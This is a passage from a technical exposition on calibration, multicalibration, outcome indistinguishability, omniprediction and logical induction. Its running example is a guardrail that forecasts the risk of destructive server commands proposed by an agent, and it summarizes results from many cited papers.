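The driver can reduce the problem by adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that a smooth calibration error of ε per round then gives a regret of order √ε. For ε = 0.002, the regret is about 0.045 per decision, ignoring constants, or more than four times the loss from blocking a command.

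The decision guarantee is also difficult to estimate from data. In an example from Bairaktari and colleagues, a perfectly calibrated predictor spreads its forecasts evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so almost surely no two forecasts in a sample are equal. In hindsight, a decision-maker could therefore replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it. If the payoff depends on squared error, the measured swap regret is at least 1/9 at any sample size, although the true value is zero. Their solution is for users to round forecasts before acting, so that each rounded value occurs often enough to check. A guardrail's operator could do this without changing the predictor.

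A calibration measure that protects decision-makers can also reward dishonest forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) considers measures that meet two requirements. They must bound the regret of everyone who acts on the forecasts, compared with the best single action in hindsight, and they must give honest 50% forecasts of T fair coin tosses an error of order √T at most. The paper proves that under any such measure, in some cases an honest forecaster's error is of order T while a dishonest forecaster can keep its error to order √T. One cause is that a tiny change in a forecast near a threshold can change a decision. The conflict largely disappears if random noise slightly blurs the true probabilities, and the paper gives a measure that meets both aims in that setting.

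### The comparisons that swap regret leaves out

The constant guardrail has no swap regret, because its 500 losses over 100,000 commands cost 500, while blocking every command would have cost 1,000. The sorting guardrail has no swap regret either, but its total cost is only 190, with 90 from losses and 100 from blocked commands. Swap regret compares a decision-maker only with rules that replace one of its actions with another every time, so it doesn't count the 310 that the constant guardrail could have saved with better information.

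It also leaves out rules based on information the operator already has. If most of the losses come from commands that touch the backups, blocking those commands could lead to much smaller losses than allowing everything. But the constant guardrail takes the same action for all commands, so no swap can treat the backup commands differently. The comparison also holds the sequence of commands fixed, so it doesn't account for how a different decision would have changed what the agent proposed next.

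## Can a predictor be calibrated on many overlapping groups at once?

The constant guardrail, which gives every server command a 0.5% risk, is calibrated even if most of the danger comes from one kind of command. Suppose that 410 of the 500 destructive commands touch the backups:

| Commands | Number | Forecast | Expected losses | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the backups | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 410 |
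| All others | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 | 90 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 500 |

The totals agree, but the forecast is about eight times too low for the backup commands and five times too high for the rest. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail lets all 410 through, even though the text of a command shows whether it touches the backups.

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group of a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent a form of discrimination. Their example is a lender that assigns the same low chance of repayment to everyone in a poor community. These forecasts may be right on average for the community, but they keep its creditworthy members from getting loans.

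For the definition, take a group and a forecast value v, and call the cases in the group with that forecast a cell. A predictor is multicalibrated to within α if, in every cell,

| frequency of the event in the cell − v | ≤ α

The definition exempts a small share of each group, at most α, because the frequency in a cell with only three cases is unreliable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the average true probability instead of the frequency, but the two are nearly equal in large cells.

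Multiaccuracy, as Kim, Ghorbani and Zou called it in 2019, is a weaker property that requires only that the average forecast in each group match the frequency of the outcome in that group. Suppose a guardrail forecasts 8.2% for a random half of the backup commands and 0% for the rest. The average forecast is 4.1%, which is correct, so the guardrail is accurate on average for this group. But it isn't calibrated on the group, and with a 1% threshold it lets through about 205 destructive backup commands.

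### Correcting one cell at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave an algorithm that makes any predictor multicalibrated. In a simplified form, it works on a sample of cases with known outcomes:

1. Start with any forecasts.
2. Look for a cell that is not too small and whose frequency differs from its forecast by more than α.
3. Change the forecast in that cell to the observed frequency.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such cell remains.

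Take two groups, the backup commands and all commands, and let α be 0.25 percentage points. At the start, the group of all commands is perfectly calibrated, but the backup commands have a gap of 3.6 points. The first correction raises their forecast to 4.1%. This upsets the group of all commands, because the 90,000 commands that still have a 0.5% forecast cause losses only 0.1% of the time. The second correction lowers their forecast to 0.1%:

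| | Actual frequency | Starting forecast | After first correction | After second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup commands | 4.1% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| All others | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Total squared error | | 497.5 | 484.5 | 483.1 |

The constant guardrail has turned into the sorting guardrail.

Since a correction in one group can spoil the calibration of another, it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever stops. The proof that it does uses the squared error in the last row of the table. Suppose a cell has n cases with outcomes y, a forecast of v and an observed frequency of u. Changing the forecast from v to u lowers the total squared error by

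Σ(y − v)² − Σ(y − u)² = n(u − v)²

For the first correction, this is 10,000 × 0.036², or about 13. If every corrected cell contains at least a share β of all cases, each correction lowers the average squared error by more than α²β. The average starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes fewer than 1/(α²β) corrections. The constant guardrail needed two corrections. Its average squared error is only about 0.005, so with α at 0.25 percentage points and β at 1%, the upper bound is about 80,000 corrections.

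The same calculation shows why multicalibration is compatible with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose average squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds that of the best predictor in the set by at most 6α. Corrections that change a predictor's forecasts a lot also make it more accurate.

### A guarantee without a true model

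The proof uses only the frequency of losses in each cell. It requires no hypothesis about how commands cause losses, and the true probabilities can be arbitrarily complicated. The finished predictor is a starting forecast followed by a list of corrections, each of the form "if the command is in this group and its forecast is now v, change it to u". The length of the list depends on α and the sizes of the groups, but not on the complexity of the servers. A predictor much simpler than the servers can therefore be multicalibrated without the realizability assumption that the Bayesian harm bounds required.

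This version of the algorithm does not assume realizability, but it does need a sample drawn at random from the same population as the cases it will later predict. An agent that changes its habits violates this requirement. Even with a good sample, the algorithm can fit chance patterns in the data, because each correction determines which cells it examines next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with methods from differential privacy, which add noise to each answer the algorithm gets from the data so that no single case has much influence.

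The algorithm can easily find a cell to correct among a few dozen listed groups, but there can be far more. If each command has 1,000 yes-or-no attributes and every combination of four attributes defines a group, there are about 41 billion groups. The algorithm could avoid checking them one by one by using a program called a weak agnostic learner. Given labelled cases, if some rule in a given class matches the labels noticeably better than chance, the learner finds a rule that also does, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to be correct.

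One can use such a learner by giving each case a label based on the difference between its outcome and its forecast. If a group's forecasts are badly calibrated, membership in that group correlates with the labels, so the learner will find a useful correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that any algorithm for multicalibration can serve as a weak agnostic learner for the same class. Weak agnostic learning is known to be hard, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some classes must grow as some power of the number of groups.

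### How much data it takes

The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows steeply with the accuracy required. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures a group's error by adding up the gaps in all its cells, each weighted by the cell's share of all cases, and takes the largest error over the groups. It shows that reducing this error to ε takes about 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better if the collection of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Plain calibration takes about 1/ε². For an error of 1%, ignoring constants, that is a million samples for multicalibration and 10,000 for plain calibration. The bound for the original multicalibration algorithm, converted to the same measure, is 1/ε⁷, or 100 trillion samples.

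Plain calibration takes few samples because a predictor can forecast the overall average for everyone. With some collections of groups, this no longer works. In the hard case used for the proof, the true probability rises in roughly 1/ε steps, and the groups are chosen so that a multicalibrated predictor has to get almost every step right. Estimating one step to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³.

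With a fixed number of groups, the rate falls back to 1/ε², because every case belongs to some combination of the groups and a predictor can forecast the observed frequency for each combination. However, k groups have up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a thousand for ten groups and a million billion for fifty. The better rate is therefore of little use to an operator with many groups.

### Groups against an adversary

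Multicalibration is also possible without a random sample, even when an opponent chooses the outcomes. The game is the one Foster and Vohra studied, except that both players see a context, such as the text of a command, before each forecast. The context determines which groups the round belongs to. Each group's calibration error is calculated over only that group's rounds, and the multicalibration error is the largest of these errors.

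Known algorithms keep this error to the order of T^(2/3) × √(log of the number of groups), up to further logarithmic factors. This bound grows slowly with the number of groups. For a million groups, the square root is about 3.7. The exponent 2/3 follows from Hart's argument, in which an honest forecaster's error from rounding and luck is of order T^(2/3) in every group at once.

In plain calibration, a dishonest forecaster can sometimes do better than T^(2/3). *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina et al., 2026) proves that with groups, no forecaster can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. In the proof, an adversary reveals the true chance of rain as the context in each round, and this chance cycles through about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values between 25% and 75%. The three groups are the rounds where the forecast is well above the true chance, well below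 it, or close to it.

In a game of a million rounds, the chance of rain might cycle through 25%, 26% and so on up to 75%, each coming up about 19,600 times. An honest forecaster ends with a calibration error of about 2,700 from luck alone. A forecaster that always says 50% has a plain calibration error of only about 380, because it rains about half the time. But its forecast is too high whenever the true chance is below 50%, by 13 percentage points on average, and this adds up to an error of about 64,000 in the group of forecasts that are too high. Collina and colleagues proved that mixing the two strategies doesn't help. If the forecaster is often dishonest, it has a large error in one of the first two groups, and if it is often honest, the error from luck remains in the third, even if it picks its honest rounds cleverly.

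These three groups depend on the forecast as well as the context. If the groups depend only on the context, as the group of backup commands does, calibrating on a fixed number of them is no harder than plain calibration, since the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. But Collina and colleagues showed that the T^(2/3) limit applies again, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of groups can grow like (log T)³.

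So far, this difference is mostly theoretical, because the best known forecaster for plain calibration improves only slightly on T^(2/3). Group size matters more to an operator, because the bound applies to a group's total error. Over a million commands, a total error of 10,000 averages 1% per command for the group of all commands, but the same total allows every forecast in a group of 10,000 commands to be completely wrong.

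### Adapting to easier data

Real servers rarely produce sequences as hard as this adversary's. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives a single algorithm that keeps the T^(2/3) guarantee but does better on easier sequences. The algorithm starts with the whole interval from 0 to 1 and can forecast only its midpoint, 50%. Once it has used an interval often enough, it splits the interval in half and forecasts the midpoint of one of the halves instead.

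Hart's proof has two sources of error, rounding and chance, and the algorithm splits an interval when the rounding error overtakes the error from chance. After n forecasts in an interval of width w, rounding can add an error of about nw, while chance adds about √n, ignoring logarithms, so the split comes when n reaches 1/w². The grid therefore becomes fine only where the algorithm forecasts often, and errors from chance add up over fewer forecast values.

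Without groups, the error is of order √T if the chance of the event is constant, and √(JT) if the sequence has J stretches with a constant chance in each. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.1% per round for one stretch and 0.3% for ten. The advantage over the worst case disappears at about 100 stretches. With groups, a sequence can be easy even if the chance changes every round, provided that a simple score computed from the context predicts the changes and the groups can express the score's thresholds.

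In October 2026, the same researchers extended the approach to events with more than two outcomes in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*. A guardrail might have to forecast which of ten kinds of damage a command will do, including none. The worst case is then very bad. With n possible outcomes, the error is of order

n^(1/(s+2)) × T^((s+1)/(s+2))

where s is the number of independent directions in which the true probabilities vary, at most n − 1. For ten outcomes and a million rounds, s = 9 gives an error of about 35% per round, so the guarantee is almost useless. If the probabilities are always a mixture of two fixed patterns in changing proportions, s is 1 and the error is about 2%. If they never change, s is 0 and the error is about 0.3%. The algorithm doesn't need to know s in advance, and no forecaster can beat these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

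### What happens on real data

The first large test suggested that many predictors hardly need the correction algorithm. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, compared ordinary training, training followed by standard recalibration, and training followed by multicalibration. They used five tabular datasets (such as census and credit records), two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on the tabular data and 1,700 times on the text and images, and measured a smoothed calibration error in the worst group.

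On tabular data, predictors that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated on the groups too, and the algorithms brought no statistically significant improvement for simple neural networks. This may be because a large gap in a cell means that a simple change would lower the squared error, as the proof that the algorithm stops shows. Training that already drives the error down would then leave few such gaps, at least for groups that the model can recognize.

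Multicalibration algorithms helped more where training had left larger errors. On a medical survey, they cut the worst-group error of naive Bayes, a simple and poorly calibrated classifier, from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts all forecasts with one increasing function and ignores the groups, reached 0.122. On tissue images, multicalibration cut the error of a large vision model from 0.07 to 0.02. On a dataset of online comments, it cut a language model's error from 0.06 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reached 0.032. The multicalibration algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings, and they needed data that could otherwise have been used for training, which in one case lowered accuracy by about 2%. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a standard method first and then checking the worst group.

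*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studied predictors trained on incomplete or indirect labels. It used four tabular datasets and six kinds of predictor, as well as larger image and text models. These predictors were initially less well calibrated than those in earlier work, so correcting them was especially useful.

Language models also make systematic errors on recognizable groups. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight model families in more than 100 languages and found consistent differences in calibration between English and other languages. A user who writes in another language therefore can't rely on a confidence score checked only in English.

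Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, corrected such confidence scores directly. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions from four benchmarks and estimated the probability that each answer was right. One set of groups came from the topic of the question. The other came from the model's written reasoning, which a second language model labelled by answering questions such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table gives the Brier score on answers not used for the corrections:

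| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Plain calibration, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Plain calibration achieved 65% to 86% of the total improvement, which fits the advice to try it first. But adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the score by a further 4.5% to 15%.

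The computer-security answers show where the extra improvement came from. Among those given 70–80% confidence by the topic-corrected predictor, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so the predictor looked calibrated. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the remaining 53. The sample has fewer than 100 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a 40-point difference is too large to attribute to chance.

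The method needs features of the written reasoning that correlate with errors, but the reasoning need not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. It also needs labelled answers to the kind of questions the model will face, and each corrected predictor did best on the benchmark it was fitted to.

### Who chooses the groups?

The main objection to multicalibration as a safety guarantee is that it protects only the groups in the collection. Nobody would have found the errors in the computer-security answers by checking topics alone, because someone had to think of looking at the reasoning. Fedorova and colleagues give a small example with three cases, one of which is in no group. The forecast for that case is 20%, and the algorithm never corrects it, although the true probability is 60%. Adding a group of all cases would cover it only on average, and an average hid the backup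 commands in the first table.

No useful predictor can be calibrated on every possible group. Hansen and colleagues point out that the cases a predictor gets wrong are themselves a group, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated on that group. An auditor who finds a badly forecast group after the fact can't tell whether the errors came from a flaw in the predictor or from chance.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define the groups by a type of rule instead of listing them. The predictor must be calibrated on every sufficiently large group that some rule of that type can pick out using the information available at the time of the forecast. The next step is to replace groups with more general tests of the forecasts.

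This helps cover hazards that nobody has foreseen. Suppose that restore commands often destroy records when they run at night, on a nearly full disk, under an old version of the software. If the logs record these four attributes and the collection contains every combination of four, the algorithm will find the group even if no engineer suspects it, provided that the group is large enough and the losses appear in the data. A handwritten list of topics would probably have missed it.

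The group has to be fairly common. Hansen and colleagues used only groups with more than 0.5% of the data, because the algorithms tend to overfit smaller ones. For the server, that means more than 500 of the 100,000 commands. Searching a rich collection of groups may also be hard. It requires learners that are hard to obtain in theory, although Hansen and colleagues note that they are usually easy to construct in practice with ordinary training.

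No choice of groups can reveal a hazard that has not yet caused any harm. Suppose a cautious engineer sets the risk of a new kind of command at 2%, and the first 1,000 such commands run without a loss. If these commands form a group, the algorithm corrects the 2% to zero. This correction is reasonable if the engineer was wrong, but dangerous if the commands are harmless only until some condition changes. A Bayesian guardrail with a long shortlist of theories could keep blocking the commands, as in the example of tampering with the logs.

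## What does it mean for predictions to be indistinguishable from reality?

Multicalibration compares forecasts with frequencies inside groups. A more general requirement is that nobody can tell real outcomes apart from outcomes drawn at random according to a predictor's forecasts. Suppose a tester sees one server command from the logs and an outcome, either "records lost" or "records safe". The outcome is either what really happened or a random draw that uses the guardrail's forecast as the probability of a loss. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, call a predictor outcome indistinguishable if no test in a chosen class can tell the real outcomes from the drawn ones.

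A test here is a program that accepts or rejects what it receives. Its advantage is the difference between two acceptance rates, and for every test in the class this must not exceed a tolerance ε:

| P(test accepts a case with its real outcome) − P(test accepts a case with a drawn outcome) | ≤ ε

Suppose a test accepts a case when the command touches the backups and records are lost. In the example of 100,000 commands, 410 backup commands destroyed records, so the test accepts 0.41% of cases with real outcomes. The constant guardrail gives each of the 10,000 backup commands a 0.5% risk, so outcomes drawn from its predictions include about 50 such losses, and the test accepts 0.05% of cases. The test's advantage is the difference between these rates, 0.36 percentage points. Its advantage against the sorting guardrail is zero, because that guardrail gives backup commands a 4.1% risk, which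 matches their real loss rate.

An indistinguishable predictor has to match the acceptance rate that the real outcomes produce. A higher rate is as bad as a lower one, so acceptance does not mean approval. In Sandroni's theorem about testing experts, by contrast, an ignorant forecaster only needs to be as likely to pass as the true expert with the worst chance of passing.

The tolerance ε has to be small compared with the frequency of the event. If a guardrail gives every command a 0% risk, outcomes sampled from its predictions include no losses, but they differ from the real outcomes in only 500 of 100,000 cases. No test of a single case can therefore have an advantage above 0.5 percentage points, so this guardrail passes every such test when ε is 1%.

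A tester who sees many cases at once can do much better than one who sees a single case. Among 1,000 random commands, there are on average 4.1 real losses of backup records, while the constant guardrail's draws contain an average of 0.5. A test that accepts when it finds at least two losses will accept about 92% of real batches and 9% of drawn ones. If we replace the real outcomes in a batch of m cases with drawn ones, one at a time, each replacement changes the acceptance rate by at most the single-case tolerance, so the tester's advantage on the batch is at most m times that tolerance.

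Checking a finished predictor requires finding good tests. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) finds them by training a distinguisher on held-out data, so people don't have to guess where the classifier is wrong.

### What the tester may see

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of indistinguishability, based on how much access the tester has to the predictor. In the table, s is the size of the largest test, q is the number of times a test may query the predictor, and d is the number of bits describing each case. The sizes omit constants, including those in the exponents.

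| Level | What the tester sees besides the case and its outcome | Size of a predictor that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | s/ε² |
| Sample access | the forecast for this case | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | the forecast for any case it asks about | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| Code access | the predictor's program | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

A tester that sees the forecasts can detect errors it might otherwise miss. The earlier guardrail gives a random half of the backup commands an 8.2% risk and the other half 0%. Without access to the forecasts, a tester can't find the error unless it can work out which commands are in which half. With sample access, it sees each forecast and can accept whenever the forecast was 0% and records were lost. This happens in about 205 real cases and never when outcomes are drawn from the forecasts.

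As with multicalibration, none of the sizes in the table depends on how complicated the world is, so the guarantee doesn't need realizability.

### Why sample access amounts to multicalibration

Indistinguishability at the sample-access level and multicalibration are nearly the same property, because we can turn groups into tests and tests into groups.

To get from indistinguishability to multicalibration, take any group and any forecast value v, and use the test that accepts if the case is in the group, the forecast is v and the event happened. With real outcomes, its acceptance rate is the cell's share of all cases times the frequency of the event in the cell. With drawn outcomes, it is the same share times v. Therefore

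advantage = share of the cell × | frequency in the cell − v |

For the backup commands under the constant guardrail, the advantage is their 10% share times the 3.6-point gap, which gives the 0.36 points found above. If no test has an advantage above ε, the gap in a cell is at most ε divided by the cell's share of the cases, so smaller cells need a smaller ε. To keep the gap to at most 0.25 points in every cell with at least 1% of the cases, ε must be at most 0.0025 × 0.01, or 0.000025.

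The other direction starts from an arbitrary test. For each forecast value v, one group contains the cases that the test would accept if the event happened, and another contains those it would accept if the event didn't happen. The cases in a group whose forecast is v form a cell. A case's groups and forecast determine which outcomes the test accepts, so its acceptance rates on real outcomes and on outcomes drawn from the forecasts can differ only if the event's frequency in some cell differs from v. Multicalibration to within α keeps that difference below α in the large cells, and the small cells that the definition exempts contain few cases. Summing over all the cells, Dwork and colleagues find that the test's advantage is at most 4α.

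The new groups are about as easy to compute as the tests they came from. Leaving the forecast value out of both arguments shows that the no-access level matches multiaccuracy, a weaker property.

### The cost of stronger tests

The predictors in the table come from one construction, which generalizes the multicalibration algorithm. It starts with a forecast of 50% for every case and looks for a test with an advantage above ε. If the test accepts more often in reality than in the draws, the construction raises the forecast for cases that the test accepts only with a loss and lowers it for cases that the test accepts only without one. As in the multicalibration proof, each update lowers the average squared error. The reduction is at least 3ε²/4, so there are at most 4/(3ε²) updates, or 133 for a tolerance of 10%.

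With sample access, each update adds two copies of the test and a little arithmetic to the predictor, so after 133 updates the predictor is at most about 400 times as large as a single test. With oracle access, each query in the test needs its own copy of the current predictor. If each test makes ten queries, every update multiplies the predictor's size by about 21, and 133 updates make it about 10¹⁷⁶ times as large as a test.

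No construction can avoid this growth in general, under a standard assumption about counting cliques. A clique is a set of nodes in a network that are all linked to each other. Known methods for counting cliques of k nodes take a number of steps that grows like the size of the network raised to a power proportional to k. But there is a shortcut if we can already count cliques of k − 1 nodes. We count those among each node's neighbours, add up the results and divide by k.

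Suppose the outcomes in the data depend on clique counts, with larger cliques in some cases than in others. A tester with oracle access can query the predictor about smaller cliques, combine the answers using the shortcut, and check the predictor's answer about larger ones. If the predictor passes the test for small cliques, the tester can use its answers to check slightly larger ones, and so on up to the largest. (The full proof also corrects for the predictor's occasional errors.) Every test is fast, but a predictor that passes them all must be able to solve the hardest problem in the data, so it has to be almost as complex as the process it predicts.

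This limits how demanding the tests can be if a predictor is to pass them while being less complex than the process it predicts. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk predictions should at least be able to query the program, because records of its past forecasts allow only weaker tests. Query access is more powerful because the tester can choose queries after seeing the case. If the tester must choose every query beforehand and keep only a short summary of the answers, a larger collection of sample-access tests can replace the query-based test.

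### How many samples

The construction needs about 1/ε² samples to measure the advantages at each update, and fresh ones each time. The total is of order

log(number of tests / (δε)) / ε⁴

where δ is the probability that the procedure fails. For a million tests, a 1% tolerance and a 10% chance of failure, that is about two billion samples, ignoring constants. A million times as many tests would raise it only to about 3.5 billion.

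In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) replaced the logarithm for the no-access level with the fat-shattering dimension, which can be finite even when there are infinitely many tests. This dimension is roughly the largest number of cases on which the tests can produce every pattern of high and low answers. They proved that it is the right measure, up to powers of 1/ε.

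Hu and colleagues also show that the number of samples needed depends on how one gives up realizability. If any predictor might be the true one, the number depends only on the tests. One could instead fix a limited class of predictors, allow the truth to lie outside it, and ask for a predictor nearly as indistinguishable from the truth as the best member of the class. They found cases where this takes arbitrarily many samples, although a constant number would be enough if the truth were in the class. Removing a test can even make the task harder, because the remaining tests may be much worse at telling the best member from the truth, which sets a stricter standard to match.

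The data need not be a random sample. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for forecasting one round at a time, for outcomes with many possible values as well as yes-or-no events. For the tests it covers, the total error over T rounds grows like √T, which is the best possible rate.

### One forecast for many decisions

Two companies might use the same guardrail but have different costs. Losing records still costs each company 1, but blocking a command costs the first 0.01, as before, and the second 0.05, so their thresholds are 1% and 5%. Machine learning practitioners would ordinarily train a separate model for each loss function, or way of scoring decisions. An omnipredictor, which Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a single predictor that serves a collection of loss functions. A user who picks the best action as if its forecasts were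 true does nearly as well as with the best rule in some comparison class, even if that rule is chosen with knowledge of the user's loss function.

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, give a short argument for why such predictors exist:

1. If nature drew its outcomes from the forecasts, the forecasts would be the true probabilities. Acting on them would then be optimal for every loss function, and no rule could do better.
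2. For each loss function and each rule, use a test that measures how much more the rule costs than acting on the forecasts. With drawn outcomes, the average is zero or more.
3. If the predictor is indistinguishable to these tests, the average with real outcomes is at least −ε. So no rule beats the forecasts by more than ε in reality either.

The constant guardrail shows what happens when indistinguishability fails. The first company acts on its forecasts by allowing everything, while the rival rule blocks all backup commands:

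| Cost to the first company | Drawn outcomes | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the constant guardrail's forecasts | 500 | 500 |
| Blocking all backup commands | 550 | 190 |

The rule would do worse by 50 if the forecasts were true, but in reality it does better by 310. Swap regret did not include this saving, but a test detects it here. The sorting guardrail's forecasts are right for both companies. They lead the first to block the backup commands, at a cost of 190, and the second to allow everything, at a cost of 500, whereas blocking the backup commands would cost it 590.

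The table also suggests a way to build an omnipredictor with less computation. The loss from acting on the forecasts is the same in both columns because the constant guardrail is calibrated. The rule's loss differs because the guardrail isn't accurate on average for the backup commands. Gopalan and colleagues proved that calibration and multiaccuracy together are enough, without full multicalibration. If the rules give yes-or-no answers, this covers every bounded loss function. Their algorithm alternates between correcting group averages and recalibrating all the forecasts, and each step lowers the squared error. If the learner guarantees a correlation of 0.1 and the error tolerance is 0.1, the best bounds they compare are about 100 calls to the learner for this combination and a million for multicalibration, ignoring constants. In their preliminary experiments, the resulting predictor was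 always competitive with the best linear predictor trained for each loss, and sometimes did better.

Omniprediction can usefully replace a posterior for people who want to choose their own loss function after the forecasts are made. But it only guarantees performance relative to the rules in the comparison class. If blocking commands at night on a nearly full disk would prevent most losses, and no rule in the class can express this policy, decisions based on an omnipredictor may not prevent them.

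### Moving to a different population

A predictor can also stay accurate on a population it was not trained on. Suppose a second server farm runs the same commands with the same risks, but half of them touch the backups, compared with 10% on the first. The second farm's true loss rate is 2.1%. The constant guardrail still forecasts 0.5%, while the sorting guardrail's average forecast rises to the correct 2.1%.

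The general argument uses a weight w(x) for each case x, which is the ratio of its frequency in the new population to its frequency in the old one. Here the weight is 5 for backup commands and about 0.56 for the rest. If y is the outcome and p(x) the forecast, then

average of y − p(x) in the new population = average of w(x) × (y − p(x)) in the old one

Let W be the largest weight. A test that accepts a loss with probability w(x)/W has an advantage equal to the size of the right-hand side divided by W. If this test is in the class, the average error in the new population is therefore at most Wε, which in this example is five times the old tolerance. Michael Kim, Christoph Kern and colleagues called this property universal adaptability in 2022. The usual method estimates the weights separately for each new population. Here a single predictor covers every population whose weights are in the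 class, and the developer need not know in advance which one it will be used on.

Two conditions limit its use for safety. The same case must carry the same risk in both populations, a condition that fails if a software update makes a harmless command dangerous. The old data must also contain the kinds of cases found in the new population, since a command that never appeared in the old data would have infinite weight.

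### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

A script's code and the contents of a disk determine whether running the script will delete the disk's backups, but working out the answer may take longer than the operator can wait. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a logical question like this. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it.

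*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this standard with a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the claim. A slow process proves theorems one after another, while traders buy and sell at the current prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits with a polynomial-time strategy while risking only limited losses.

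This condition implies a form of calibration. If claims priced at 30 cents turned out true 80% of the time, a trader could keep buying them and gain 50 cents a share on average. For the same reason, a logical inductor gives a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if no fast method predicts the digits. But a trader with limited funds may wait a long time for its claims to settle, so the basic theorem allows the frequency of true claims to differ from the price for long stretches, as long as it keeps returning to it.

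The algorithm sets prices much as defensive forecasting chooses forecasts against the gambler Skeptic. For any trader whose orders change continuously with the prices, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one and, each day, looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

Outcome indistinguishability and logical induction both call forecasts good if opponents of limited power can't find a usable flaw in them, rather than comparing the forecasts with a true model. Logical induction allows a much broader set of opponents, every polynomial-time trader, but its guarantee holds only in the limit. A logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days, so it could price every claim at random for the first billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their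 algorithm wastes resources, converges slowly and is impractical. Outcome indistinguishability gives an operator a guarantee they can use, with a known tolerance after a known number of samples, but it covers only a specified list of tests.

### Passing every test and still disagreeing

Suppose two guardrails make the same forecasts for all commands except one, which occurs once in 100,000 cases. The first guardrail gives that command a 0% risk and lets it run, while the second gives it a 100% risk and blocks it. Changing the command's outcome changes any test's acceptance rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, so if one guardrail passes a test by more than that, the other passes too.

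Larger disagreements are easier to detect. Suppose one guardrail's forecasts exceed the other's by at least 50 points on some set of commands. Whatever the real frequency of losses on that set, at least one guardrail's average forecast is off by 25 points or more. Feinberg and Stewart's joint test of experts is based on this idea. If the set is in the test class and ε is 0.1 points, both guardrails can pass only if the set contains at most 0.4% of commands.

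However, the set may not be in the class. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which every outcome is already determined, half of them 1 and half 0, but no efficient program can tell which cases are which. A predictor that assigns 50% to every case passes every efficient test, and so does one that predicts every outcome correctly, although their predictions differ by 50 percentage points on every case. On a server, the cases might be encrypted scripts, 2% of which are destructive. Tests that can't break the encryption will pass both a guardrail without the key that assigns 2% to every script and a guardrail with the key that assigns 100% to the destructive scripts and 0% to the rest.

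Requiring the forecasts themselves to look like the true probabilities would remove such disagreements, but this requirement is too strict. Dwork and colleagues show that when the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a single simple test of this kind forces the predictor to be close to them on average, so passing it is as hard as learning the true probabilities. Collecting better information is more realistic. If the logs begin to record what the scripts do once decrypted, new tests become possible, and the construction can continue from the current predictor instead of starting again. Each improvement brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities by at least some minimum amount, so the number of improvements is limited.

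Unlike the two guardrails, two programs that correctly compute an exact posterior from the same prior and data must agree on every question, even about a command that nobody has run before. But this agreement depends on the shared prior, and two Bayesians with different priors can disagree about a new command as much as the guardrails do. Even with a shared prior, the programs can agree on a wrong answer if every theory in the set is false.

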